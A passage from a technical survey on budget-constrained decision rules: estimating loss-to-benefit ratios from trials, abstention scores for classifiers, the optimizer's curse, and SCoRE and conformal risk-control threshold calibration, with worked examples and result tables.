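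The inverse ratio again avoids this, but it is also sensitive to errors in estimating small losses. If B's loss is estimated as 0.01 instead of 0.04, B's inverse ratio rises from 5 to 20, above A's 10.

Statistical theory often rules out near-zero denominators by assumption. *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026), which covers quantities such as the cost per additional year of healthy life, requires the average effect in the denominator to be at least a fixed distance from zero. A ranking needs a ratio for every group of cases, so the assumption would have to hold in every group. *Beyond Differences* (2026) was motivated by industrial data in which few people responded, so small errors in the estimated baseline could produce large errors in the ratio. Its method turns estimating the ratio into two classification problems and never divides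 by the baseline.

Kalashnov and colleagues suggest a simpler repair, adding a small constant to the loss of every treated case. This makes the ratio more stable but biases the ranking towards cases with high benefits. Adding 0.02 to each of the five types' losses leaves their order unchanged, but adding 0.03 puts C ahead of B.

Errors in the two models can also compound, as *Improve ROI with Causal Learning and Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If the loss estimate is 20% too high and the benefit estimate 20% too low, the ratio is 50% too high, which is enough to move B from 0.20 to 0.30, level with C. Errors in the same direction would cancel, but separately fitted models have no particular reason to err in the same direction.

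The plug-in method also estimates more than it needs to when the ratio is simpler than its parts. Some customers respond strongly to any offer, so they bring in a lot of revenue and cost a lot. Suppose the expected benefit is proportional to exp(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) and the expected loss to exp(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅). The benefit per unit of loss is then proportional to exp(x₁ − x₅), which depends on only two features. The plug-in method still has to estimate the effects of the other three on both the benefit and the loss, precisely enough for those effects to cancel.

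### Benefits and losses from a randomised trial

Benefit and loss are differences between the outcomes of accepting and rejecting a case, but past records show only one of those outcomes for each case. Comparing patients who went to intensive care with patients who stayed on the ward would be misleading if doctors sent the sickest to intensive care. A trial that assigns patients at random solves this problem.

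Let W be 1 if a patient in the trial received the treatment and 0 otherwise, and let Y and C be the observed outcome and cost. Write Y₁ and Y₀ for the outcomes the patient would have with and without treatment. If a share h of the patients with features x received the treatment, then

Cov[Y, W | x] = h E[Y₁ | x] − h (h E[Y₁ | x] + (1 − h) E[Y₀ | x]) = h(1 − h) r(x).

The same steps give Cov[C, W | x] = h(1 − h) l(x). The factor h(1 − h) cancels when we divide, so

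l(x) / r(x) = Cov[C, W | x] / Cov[Y, W | x].

Suppose half of the short-stay patients in the hospital example receive intensive care. Those patients spend 5 days there and have an 85% survival rate, while the rest spend no days there and have an 80% survival rate. The covariance of treatment with days in intensive care is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, and its covariance with survival is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Their ratio is 100 bed-days per life, as before.

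Kalashnov and colleagues prove this for any data in which treatment is as good as random among cases with the same features, and each kind of case had some chance of both treatment and no treatment. Ordinary hospital records meet the first condition only if x contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, which is hard to verify.

Economists have long estimated the same ratio for a different purpose. Suppose a lottery offers places on a training course, and only some of the winners attend. Under certain assumptions, the lottery's effect on earnings divided by its effect on attendance is the effect of the course on people who attended because they won. The lottery is called an *instrumental variable*. If we replace the lottery with W and attendance with C, the ratio becomes the benefit per unit of cost, so any method for estimating the economists'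 ratio can also estimate the score.

The economist must assume that winning the lottery affects earnings only through attendance. The hospital doesn't need to assume that bed-days cause survival, because it only wants to know the treatment's effect on each.

### Estimating the ratio directly

Let ρ(x) = r(x)/l(x) be the benefit per unit of loss. This is the inverse of the index used so far, so cases with higher values come first. Write Ỹ, C̃ and W̃ for the outcome, cost and treatment after subtracting their averages among cases with the same features. Rearranging the ratio of covariances gives

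E[ W̃ (Ỹ − ρ(x) C̃) | x ] = 0.

An analyst can solve this equation for the function ρ without first estimating r and l. The analyst must still estimate the three averages, but small errors in them have little effect. For example, an error in the average outcome is multiplied by W̃, which averages zero.

Kalashnov and colleagues develop two estimators from the equation. One assumes that ρ is a linear function of the features. It divides the data into parts, estimates the averages for each part from the other parts, and finds the coefficients by two-stage least squares, a standard instrumental-variable method. The errors in the coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past cases, even if the estimates of the averages improve more slowly.

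The other estimator uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort the past cases into small groups by their features. The forest weights each past case by how often it falls into the same group as a new case x. The estimate of ρ(x) is the weighted covariance of Y and W divided by the weighted covariance of C and W. The splits are chosen to separate cases with different values of ρ, so the trees tend not to split on a feature that raises benefit and loss in the same proportion. Existing software for "instrumental forests" does the whole calculation if the analyst enters W as the instrument and C as the treatment.

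The forest still divides one estimate by another, so small denominators can still cause problems. The added constant mentioned above is a fix for this estimator.

### How much benefit the errors cost

Suppose the decision-maker accepts cases whose estimated score ρ̂(x) exceeds a threshold t. Call this rule ψ̂, and let ψ* be the optimal rule. Kalashnov and colleagues prove that

E[rψ*] − E[rψ̂] ≤ E[ l(X) · |ρ(X) − ρ̂(X)| ] + tδ, where δ = E[ l(X) (ψ*(X) − ψ̂(X)) ].

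The left side is the benefit lost by using the estimated score. The first term on the right is the average error in the score, weighted by expected loss, because a mistake about a case that uses little of the budget can misdirect only a little of it. In the other term, δ is the amount by which ψ̂ spends less than the optimal rule, and t is roughly what each unspent unit would have bought. If ψ̂ overspends, δ is negative, and the rule may even bring more benefit than ψ* by breaking the budget. (The paper's text gives δ the opposite sign, but this is what its formula implies.)

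To prove the bound, use r = ρl to write the lost benefit as

tδ + E[ l (ρ − t)(ψ* − ψ̂) ].

Cases where the rules agree contribute nothing to the expectation. If ψ* accepts a case and ψ̂ rejects it, then ρ̂ is at most t, so ρ − t is at most ρ − ρ̂. If ψ̂ accepts a case and ψ* rejects it, then ρ̂ is above t, so t − ρ is less than ρ̂ − ρ. Each disagreement therefore contributes at most l|ρ − ρ̂|.

The proof also shows that the bound is often pessimistic because it counts the errors on all cases, while only errors that move a case across the threshold reduce the benefit. With the five types and a budget of 0.054, suppose the estimate of ρ for type A is 7 instead of 10. The ranking stays the same, so the decision-maker loses nothing, although the bound allows a loss of 0.2 × 0.08 × 3 = 0.048. If A's estimate is correct but D's is 3.5 instead of 2, the error is half as large, but it puts D ahead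 of C, which has a score of 3.33. The benefit then falls by 0.0133, close to the bound of 0.015.

If every score is off by about ε, only cases within about ε of the threshold can end up on the wrong side. When the scores are spread smoothly, the share of such cases is proportional to ε, and the benefit lost on each is at most proportional to ε. The total loss is then proportional to ε², so halving the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter.

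Learning whom to treat therefore takes far fewer observations than learning how well the treatment works for everyone. In a population divided into M groups, estimating every group's treatment effect to within ε takes on the order of M/ε² observations. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Casacuberta and Hardt, 2026) shows that, for natural distributions of the effects, on the order of M/ε are enough to reach the same total benefit. With 20 groups and ε = 0.05, that is 400 observations instead of 8,000, ignoring constant factors. On data from several real trials, the paper's method found nearly optimal allocations from surprisingly few samples.

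### Simulations and a health insurance lottery

Kalashnov and colleagues compared their estimators with a plug-in baseline that fits one forest for the benefit and another for the cost, then takes the ratio of their predictions. They call this baseline "direct ratio", although it doesn't estimate the ratio directly. It is equivalent to a method that Wang, Fu and Zeng proposed in 2018.

In the main simulation, each person has 12 features, half the people in the trial receive the treatment, and the benefit and cost follow the exponential formulas above. The budget is 1 per person, about half of what treating everyone would cost. The table shows how much each method's average benefit per person exceeds that of a lottery with the same budget, over 500 repetitions.

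| Method | 200 training cases | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental forest | 0.460 | 0.496 | 0.507 |
| Linear score | 0.432 | 0.494 | 0.510 |
| Direct ratio (plug-in) | 0.321 | 0.412 | 0.457 |
| Ranking by benefit alone | 0.153 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| Net monetary benefit | 0.475 | 0.497 | 0.509 |
| Net monetary benefit with a safety margin | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.344 |

The forest's advantage over the plug-in method falls from 43% with 200 training cases to 11% with 1,000. The linear score does well even though the true ratio is not linear, presumably because a linear score can still put most cases in the right order.

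Net monetary benefit, with its fixed weight on cost, does as well as the forest but cannot hit a budget exactly. With 500 training cases, it spent 0.996 on average (standard deviation 0.133), so it would exceed the budget about half the time. The version with a safety margin, which adapts an approach from Liyang Sun's *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (2021), spent only 0.789 on average and lost a third of the gain.

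The simulation favours direct estimation because three of the features that matter cancel out of the ratio. In a version with unpredictable costs, where everyone had the same expected cost, the four ranking methods performed about equally. The researchers also consider the plug-in method reasonable when benefits and costs vary in unrelated ways.

Their real data come from Oregon, which in 2008 held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The benefit is reporting good health a year later. The loss is either the number of prescribed medications or the number of outpatient visits, counted as zero for people who did not win the lottery. The samples contained 18,062 and 23,119 people, and half of each was used to fit the scores and half to test them. Larger households had a better chance of winning, so the researchers adjusted for household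 size.

| Method | Medications: gain at a budget of 1 | Medications: area | Visits: gain at a budget of 1 | Visits: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental forest | 1.30 | 0.0178 | 0.86 | 0.0083 |
| Direct ratio (plug-in) | 1.43 | 0.0131 | 0.95 | 0.0070 |
| Linear score | 1.13 | 0.0145 | 0.13 | 0.0025 |
| Ranking by benefit alone | 0.72 | 0.0071 | 0.63 | 0.0063 |

Each gain is the share of people in good health minus the share under random choice with the same budget, in percentage points. The standard errors are 0.4 to 0.5 points. The area adds up the gain over all budgets. With a budget of one medication per person, random choice raises the share in good health by 2.3 points and the forest by 3.6.

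The plug-in method does slightly better at a budget of 1 and the forest does better over all budgets, but the differences are too small to show which method is better. Even the advantage over ranking by benefit alone is uncertain at a budget of 1. Evidence from marketing favours direct estimation more. *Direct Heterogeneous Causal Learning for Resource Allocation Problems in Marketing* (Zhou et al., 2022) found that a single model of the benefit–cost ratio consistently beat separate models of benefit and cost, which did especially badly on marketing data. A single model is therefore most attractive when data are scarce or when the same people tend to have high benefits and high costs.

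### Scores for classifiers that may abstain

When a classifier may decline to answer and all answers are equally valuable, the decision-maker only needs to rank cases by expected loss, so there is no ratio to estimate. The decision-maker doesn't need a trial either, because a labelled example shows what the loss from answering would have been.

Franc and colleagues describe three ways to learn this ranking. The plug-in method multiplies the classifier's probability for each possible label by the loss if that label is the true one, and adds up the results. The second method trains a regression model to predict the loss from the features. The third learns the order directly. For each ordered pair of examples i and j, including each example paired with itself, it adds the loss of i to a total whenever i's score is no higher than j's. With three examples whose losses are 0, 0 and 1, the total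 is 1 if the bad example has the highest score and 3 if it has the lowest. A smooth version of this total is easy to minimise. Franc and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, regression and direct ranking both recover the correct order.

Alvin Heng and Harold Soh's *Know When to Abstain* approaches the problem through likelihood ratios. Let q(x) be the chance that the classifier's answer to x is correct, and π its overall accuracy. Let p_c and p_w be the densities of inputs among its correct and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule,

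q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = π / (1 − π) · p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Ranking by q is therefore the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio. A classifier computes a raw number for each class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is an optimal score if it equals q.

Another common score is the gap between the two largest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two largest probabilities. With two classes, this is the log-odds of being correct, so it is optimal under the same condition. With more classes, it is approximately optimal if the total probability of the classes below the top two is negligible compared with the runner-up's.

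The gap between the top two classes is less sensitive to overconfidence or underconfidence than the maximum probability is. Suppose a classifier assigns 60% and 40% to two classes on one image, and 50% to one class and 10% to each of five others on a second image. The first image looks safer if we rank by maximum probability. If engineers double all the logits to make the classifier more confident, the maximum probabilities become 69% and 83%, and the order reverses. The gap is larger for the second image both before and after the change. The correct order depends on which set of probabilities matches the true accuracy.

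#### Measuring distance to past mistakes

Heng and Soh also propose two scores that don't use the classifier's probabilities. Both start from the feature vector that a neural network computes for each input and divide the training examples into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong.

Δ-MDS fits a normal distribution to each class within each group, with a separate centre for each class and a covariance matrix shared across the group. The score is the difference between a new input's squared Mahalanobis distances to the nearest centre in the correct group and the nearest centre in the wrong group. These distances give less weight to deviations in directions where the data vary more. For a normal distribution, the squared distance is −2 times the log density plus a constant. If each group followed a single normal distribution, the score would therefore be a log-likelihood ratio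 up to scale and a constant. With many classes, it is an approximation because it uses only the nearest centre in each group.

Δ-KNN does not assume normality. Let u be the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest neighbour among the N_c correct examples, and v the corresponding distance among the N_w wrong ones. A ball of radius u contains k correct examples, so their density is roughly k / (N_c V uᵈ), where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Dividing this by the density of wrong examples gives

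log(p_c / p_w) ≈ d (log v − log u) + log(N_w / N_c).

Since d and the last term are the same for every input, log v − log u ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, if there is enough data for the density estimates to be accurate. In practice, Heng and Soh average the log distances over the nearest 25 to 50 neighbours.

They tested the scores on mixtures of ordinary inputs and changed ones, such as sketches and images with noise or blur. They used seven test sets for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and four for the image classifiers EVA and ResNet50. The last column is for a language model that classifies Amazon reviews. The numbers are the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over all possible shares of accepted answers.

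| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet50 | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 8.43 | 5.43 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Logit gap | 5.67 | 4.11 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, all training examples | 11.3 | 5.60 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Neighbour distance, all training examples | 9.83 | 5.56 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Δ-MDS | 6.50 | 4.18 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Δ-KNN | 5.89 | 4.31 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Δ-MDS plus logit gap | 5.12 | 3.86 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
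| Δ-KNN plus logit gap | 5.01 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

Comparing distances to correct and wrong examples works much better than measuring distance to the training data as a whole. For CLIP, it cuts the average error rate by about 40%. But neither distance score alone beats the logit gap in any column, and on ResNet50 both do worse than the maximum probability. Adding a distance score to the logit gap lowers the error rate by 12% for CLIP, 6% for EVA and 2% for ResNet50. The distance scores do better on images that belong to none of the classifier's classes, where every answer is wrong. On those images, EVA's average error rate was 5.70% with Δ-MDS alone and 6.80% with the logit gap.

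The theory only partly supports using these scores on changed inputs. A change in the mix of inputs alone does not alter the optimal ranking. But Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN estimate densities from training examples, and a sketch may lie far from all of them, where the estimates are least reliable.

#### Does adding two optimal scores give an optimal score?

Heng and Soh justify the combined scores with a lemma about two scores, s₁ and s₂, which are increasing functions of the likelihood ratios L₁ and L₂ respectively. According to the lemma, s₁ + λs₂ is an increasing function of L₁ · L₂^λ. They call the sum optimal if the densities of correct and wrong answers have the corresponding product form.

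If both scores ranked inputs by the true likelihood ratio, they would give the same ranking, and so would any sum of them with positive weights, so adding them would gain nothing. The lemma is useful only if the two ratios capture different evidence, and in that case its proof has a gap. The proof replaces each score with the logarithm of its ratio, on the grounds that this leaves the order unchanged. This is true of each score alone, but the replacement can change the order of their sum. Suppose one input has ratios of 9 and 1, and another has 4 and 4. Adding the logarithms ranks inputs by the product of their ratios, which is 9 for the first input and 16 for the second, so the second ranks higher. Adding the ratios themselves gives 10 and 8, so the first ranks higher.

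The gap matters less for the scores in the table, since the logit gap, Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN all approximate log-likelihood ratios up to scale. The maximum softmax probability does not, but adding it to Δ-MDS gave the best result on the reviews, 13.6%.

With logarithms and λ = 1, the product L₁L₂ equals the true joint ratio if the two pieces of evidence are independent among correct answers and also among wrong ones. Without that independence, it may not. Suppose each of two signals is favourable for 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the signals tend to agree when the answer is wrong.

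| Signals | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | True likelihood ratio | Product of separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 62% | 35% | 1.8 | 4 |
| Only the first favourable | 18% | 5% | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Only the second favourable | 18% | 5% | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Neither favourable | 2% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The classifier should first release the answers on which the signals disagree, but the product puts those with two favourable signals first. The logit gap and the distance scores come from the same network, so they are probably somewhat dependent. The improvements from adding scores are therefore an experimental result, and they depend on choosing λ well. It is safer to learn the combination from labelled examples, using both scores as inputs to a regression or ranking method like those of Franc and colleagues.

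### Why accepted cases look safer than they are

Even when the estimate of each case's loss is unbiased, the estimated loss from accepted cases is too low on average. A case is more likely to fall below the threshold when its loss is underestimated, so the accepted cases include too many underestimates.

Suppose every case has an expected loss of 0.10, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.03. The half of cases with the lowest estimates have an average estimate of 0.076, and the lowest tenth have an average estimate of 0.047, but the true average is 0.10 in both groups. A decision-maker who selected cases from the lowest estimate up until the estimates added up to the budget would exceed the budget by 31% if this selected half of the cases, and by more than 100% if it selected a tenth.

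Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who introduced the idea in 2006. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some incorrect simulation results, but this finding still held.

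Selecting the cases with the lowest estimates still understates their loss when the true losses vary. Suppose the true losses are normally distributed around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the estimation errors are normal with the same standard deviation. The half with the lowest estimates then has an average estimated loss of 0.066 but a true average of 0.083. Ranking by l/r adds a similar error in the estimated benefit, because it favours cases whose benefit the model has overestimated.

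One remedy is to move each estimate towards the population average, by half the distance in this example. The estimates for the accepted cases are then right on average. If all estimates are equally precise, this leaves a ranking by expected loss unchanged. If some are less precise, it moves those further, so a small group with a few lucky results no longer ranks first. But the correction can be wrong if its assumptions about how the true losses and the errors vary are wrong.

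Fresh data avoid this dependence. Once the score and threshold are fixed, the decision-maker can apply them to cases that played no part in choosing either, and measure the losses of those the rule accepts. The errors that got the original cases accepted do not carry over to the new ones. If rejected cases also have costs, the fresh data should come from a trial. When half the people are treated, Kalashnov and colleagues in effect take everyone the rule would accept, add up twice the cost of each treated person, subtract twice the cost of each untreated person, and divide by the number of people in the whole sample. This gives an unbiased estimate of the rule's expected loss, however poor the score is. The estimate still has sampling error, so, as *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* stresses, nobody can be certain from a sample that a rule meets its budget in the population.

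## Setting the threshold so that the budget holds

After fitting a score, the decision-maker must choose a threshold. The obvious method is to pick the highest threshold at which losses on calibration data (past cases with known losses that were not used to fit the score) stay within the budget. Losses on new cases then tend to exceed the budget, because this method favours thresholds below which the calibration losses happen to be low.

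Suppose each loss is 0 or 1, the budget is 5% and there are 20 calibration cases. One loss in 20 is within the budget, so the method raises the threshold until just before the second case with a loss. The rule then accepts a new case and incurs a loss if that case is one of the two lowest-scoring cases with losses among all 21 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 21, so this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the budget.

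### Counting the new case at its worst

Bai and Jin's method, called SCoRE, corrects this by treating the new case as if it had already caused the largest possible loss. Losses must have a known maximum, and the method rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. With n calibration cases, it accepts a new case with features x if

(1 + Σ Lᵢ) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the sum covers the calibration cases whose scores are no higher than s(x). With n = 99 and α = 0.10, those losses may total at most 9. With 20 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the rule tolerates no calibration losses at all, since 1/21 is 4.8% but 2/21 is 9.5%.

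The 1 in the numerator matters less as n grows, but it sets a minimum sample size. A budget of 0.054 requires at least 18 calibration cases before the rule can accept anything. If the largest possible loss is 100 times the budget, α is 0.01 after rescaling and the minimum is 99. The method therefore needs many calibration cases when the largest possible loss is far above the budget, even if such losses are rare.

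The guarantee is that E[Lψ] ≤ α for the new case, where the expectation also averages over the calibration sample. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but last year's patients and this year's are not if the hospital changed its treatments in between.

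### Why the guarantee holds

Bai and Jin prove the guarantee with what they call a *risk-adjusted e-value*. This is a number e ≥ 0, computed from the data, that satisfies E[L e] ≤ 1, where L is the unknown loss of the new case. A large e is evidence that L is small, because otherwise the average of their product would exceed 1.

Given such a number, the decision-maker accepts the case when e ≥ 1/α. Then αe is at least 1 whenever the rule accepts, so the loss from acceptance is never more than αLe. Taking averages,

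E[Lψ] ≤ α E[L e] ≤ α.

It remains to construct e. Pretend for a moment that L is known, and let T be the highest score at which the losses of all n + 1 cases scoring up to T total at most α(n + 1). If the new case scores above T, set e = 0. Otherwise, set

e = (n + 1) / (total loss of the cases scoring up to T).

The value of T depends on which n + 1 cases there are, but not on which of them is new. By exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the average of L e is

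1/(n + 1) × Σ Lⱼ (n + 1) / (total loss of the cases scoring up to T) = 1,

where the sum covers the cases that score up to T. (If none of them has a loss, L e is zero.)

Since L is unknown, the decision-maker calculates e for every possible loss between 0 and 1 and keeps the smallest value. This is no larger than e at the true loss, so E[L e] is still at most 1. If the new case scores no higher than T, the total loss in the denominator is at most α(n + 1), so e is at least 1/α. If it scores higher, e is zero. The smallest e is therefore at least 1/α exactly when the new case scores no higher than T for every possible loss. A loss of 1 gives the strictest condition, so it is enough to check that value, which gives SCoRE's rule.

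For a loss budget, the same rule follows from *conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their method applies to any system with an adjustable setting, as long as a stricter setting never increases the loss on any case. It chooses the least strict setting at which (1 + Σ Lᵢ) / (n + 1) is at most α, where each loss Lᵢ is measured at that setting. Bai and Jin show that the two methods accept the same cases if the setting is a score threshold and rejected cases count as zero loss. The e-values become more useful under an average-loss limit, where tightening the threshold can raise the average.

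### What a poor score costs

The proof does not require the score to predict losses, so even a random score, or one that ranks cases in the worst possible order, satisfies the budget. For the five types, with a budget of 0.054 and a very large calibration sample, four scores compare as follows.

| Score | Expected loss | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-to-benefit ratio | 0.054 | 0.300 |
| Expected loss | 0.054 | 0.287 |
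| Random numbers | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| Loss-to-benefit ratio, reversed | 0.054 | 0.054 |

(Small random numbers added to the scores break the ties within each type.)

A poor score thus reduces the benefit but does not endanger the budget. This is useful because l/r is difficult to estimate well, and checking the estimate is even harder.

The analyst must fix the score without looking at the calibration losses. Trying 20 scores on the calibration data and keeping the one that accepts the most cases breaks the symmetry between old and new cases. Bai and Jin leave open how to choose a score from the same data and keep the guarantee when losses can take values other than 0 and 1.

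As n grows, the calibrated threshold converges to the one that would use up the budget exactly in the population. Bai and Jin prove that the benefit then approaches its maximum if the score ranks cases by l/r, every expected benefit is positive, and no single value of the ratio has positive probability. Calibration therefore loses no benefit in the limit, and any remaining shortfall comes from errors in the estimated ranking.

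### Calibrating an average-loss limit

For a limit β on the average loss of accepted cases, SCoRE looks at a whole batch of m new cases together. It calculates an e-value for each, then finds the largest k for which at least k cases have

e ≥ m / (βk),

and accepts those cases. Each accepted case adds L/k to the average loss, which by this inequality is at most βLe/m. Summing over the m cases gives an expected average of at most β. The argument works however strongly the e-values depend on one another, which matters because they all come from the same calibration data.

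The e-values have the same form as before, but T is now the highest score at which an estimate of the average loss is at most β. To get the estimate at a score t, the method divides

(losses up to t among the calibration cases and the new case) / (n + 1)

by

(1 + number of other new cases scoring up to t) / m.

For example, suppose there are 99 calibration cases, 100 new cases and β = 0.10. The calibration cases scoring at or below T have a total loss of 4, and 50 new cases score at or below T. If the case being tested has a loss of 1, the estimate is (5/100) / (50/100) = 0.10, and the e-value is 100/5 = 20. Accepting 50 cases requires e-values of at least 100/(0.10 × 50) = 20, so all 50 just qualify.

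The smallest e-value may come from a different assumed loss, at which T is higher. It can then be slightly below 20 for all 50 cases, and the method might accept none of them. To accept more cases, Bai and Jin divide each e-value by a random number between 0 and 1, and they prove that the limit still holds. A case with an e-value of 18 then has a 90% chance of reaching 20. They can use one random number for the whole batch or a separate one for each case. Either way, two runs on the same data may accept different cases.

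The guarantee covers the expected ratio of loss to acceptances, so the earlier warnings about that ratio apply.

### When the new cases differ

If the mix of cases has changed since the calibration data were collected but the losses for given features have not, weights can restore the guarantee. Let w(x) be the frequency of features x among new cases divided by their frequency among calibration cases. Bai and Jin's weighted rule accepts a new case if

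(w(x) + Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration cases) ≤ α,

where the sum again covers calibration cases scoring no higher than x.

In the earlier example, C shrinks from 20% to 5% of cases and D grows from 20% to 35%, so the weights are 0.25 for C, 1.75 for D and 1 for the other types. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration cases in the old proportions, with losses equal to the averages for their types, and the score is the loss-to-benefit ratio. The unweighted rule accepts A, B and about 48% of C, and again leaves much of the budget unused. With weights, the C losses count for 15 instead of 60, and the rule accepts all of C and about three quarters of D, close to the optimal 86%.

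In practice the decision-maker has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The guarantee then holds only in the limit, as the estimates converge to the true weights. Bai and Jin add a safeguard that adjusts the weights until the predicted losses below the threshold have the same weighted average among the old cases as among the new ones. With this adjustment, the budget holds in large samples if either the weights or the predicted losses are accurate.

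Weights do not help when cases with the same features have become riskier. For models that may decline to answer, Chen and Li give a bound that holds under any kind of change. It uses the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer with a score below a given threshold. The expected rate of wrong answers exceeds the budget by at most the largest increase in this share since calibration, across all thresholds. Calculating that increase requires labelled cases from the new population, and anyone who has enough of those can recalibrate instead.

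### On average or with high probability?

SCoRE's guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from a particular sample can have a true expected loss above the budget. For example, with losses of 0 or 1, a continuous score, 99 calibration cases and a budget of 10%, the true expected loss has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across samples. It exceeds the budget in about 46% of them.

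The alternative is to require, say, a 95% probability that the threshold meets the budget. In this example, the decision-maker can do that by tolerating 4 calibration losses instead of 9, because a threshold with a true loss rate above 10% would produce 4 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Tolerating 5 would raise this to 6.1%, which is more than the 5% allowed. With a tolerance of 4, the expected loss averages 5%, so half the budget goes unused on average. With 999 calibration cases, the tolerance is about 84 losses and the expected loss averages 8.5%.

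Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits the share of one class that a classifier wrongly assigns to the other, usually requires this stronger guarantee. For example, a bank might limit the share of future defaulters it approves. To keep that share below 5% with 95% confidence, the bank needs at least 59 defaulters in its calibration data. With 58, even a threshold that approves only applicants with lower risk scores than all of those defaulters would exceed the 5% limit more than 5% of the time.

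This counting argument no longer applies directly when losses can take any value between 0 and 1. A common substitute is a *uniform bound*, which limits the gap between calibration losses and true losses at every threshold at once. Bai and Jin test one version that uses Hoeffding's inequality on a grid of 101 thresholds. For 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, it subtracts 0.064 from the budget. The whole budget for the five types is 0.054, so the rule would accept nobody.

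Much of that strictness comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from the demand for confidence. With a budget of 10%, the inequality allows calibration losses to average only 3.6%, while an exact calculation for losses of 0 or 1 allows about 8.4%.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, seek a tighter bound for the average loss of accepted cases. Their certificate jointly guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that this average is below a limit, that the share of cases accepted is above a minimum, and that utility (the value of accepted cases minus a penalty for each rejection) is no lower than a given bound. The guarantee holds even though the method picks the best of many settings using the same data. If no setting meets the requirements, the method reports that.

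The gain comes from using the observed variance of the excess loss. When a rule accepts few cases, most cases contribute zero, so the variance is small. If the rule must accept at least a share π of cases, the margin for error therefore grows like 1/√π instead of 1/π as π shrinks. At π = 1%, that is a factor of 10 instead of 100. On one image-segmentation task, Yu and Liu could certify acceptance rates 22 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding bound, but on another, a simpler Hoeffding method did better.

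A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years has more reason to want high confidence, because it relies on a single calibration sample. A company that recalibrates every week on fresh data will have a loss close to the average over time, and a high-confidence rule would leave part of its budget unused most weeks. In both cases, more calibration data narrow the difference between a high-confidence rule and one that meets the budget on average.

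#### Why no rule can promise everything

Sun's *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* proves that when costs must be estimated, no rule based on a sample can both come close to the highest achievable benefit and stay within the budget with high probability, uniformly over a wide range of populations.

In the example with five types, suppose the decision-maker must treat everyone of a type alike and the budget is 0.084. If C's expected loss is 0.300, accepting A, B and C uses the budget exactly and has a benefit of 0.40. If it is 0.301, the same choice exceeds the budget, and the best choice within the budget is A and C, with a benefit of 0.36. If each individual loss is 0 or 1, telling these two populations apart would take hundreds of thousands of cases of type C. With fewer cases, a rule must either risk exceeding the budget in one population or give up a tenth of the benefit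 in the other. More data do not remove the problem, because another pair of populations can always differ by even less.

SCoRE doesn't contradict this result, because its budget holds only on average over calibration samples. Lotteries also make the conflict in the example much milder. A decision-maker who can accept 99% of C stays within the budget in both populations and loses only 0.002 of benefit. Sun proposes replacing the strict limit with a rule that can exceed the budget when the extra benefit outweighs a stated penalty.

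### How SCoRE performed

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on drug candidates, intensive-care stays, chest X-ray reports and simulated data. In each test, they fitted models of the loss and the benefit on one part of the data, calibrated on another and measured the results on a third. They averaged the drug, X-ray and simulation results over 100 runs.

| Test | Cases for fitting the models | Calibration cases | Test cases |
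|---|---|---|---|
| Drug candidates (one of four datasets) | about 360 | about 270 | up to about 270 |
| Intensive-care stays | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| X-ray reports | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Simulations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The drug dataset in the table has 906 compounds. To imitate a laboratory that screens unfamiliar molecules, the researchers made compounds more likely to enter the test set the further their molecular weight was from 400. SCoRE had to estimate the weights that correct for this change, and it still kept losses close to or below the targets. But the change was mild, since a compound with a molecular weight of 800 was only about 1.5 times as likely to enter the test set as one with a molecular weight of 400.

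For intensive care, accepting a case meant using the predicted length of stay, and the loss was again the squared error of that prediction. The predictor was trained on 5,000 additional stays. Realised losses closely followed the targets for both the budget and the average-loss limit.

For the X-ray reports, the loss was 1 for an error on a finding that the expert had marked as present and ½ for any other mismatch. The loss model used 12 measures of uncertainty, such as how much the language model's reports for the same image varied. Even with 100 calibration reports, SCoRE controlled the losses well.

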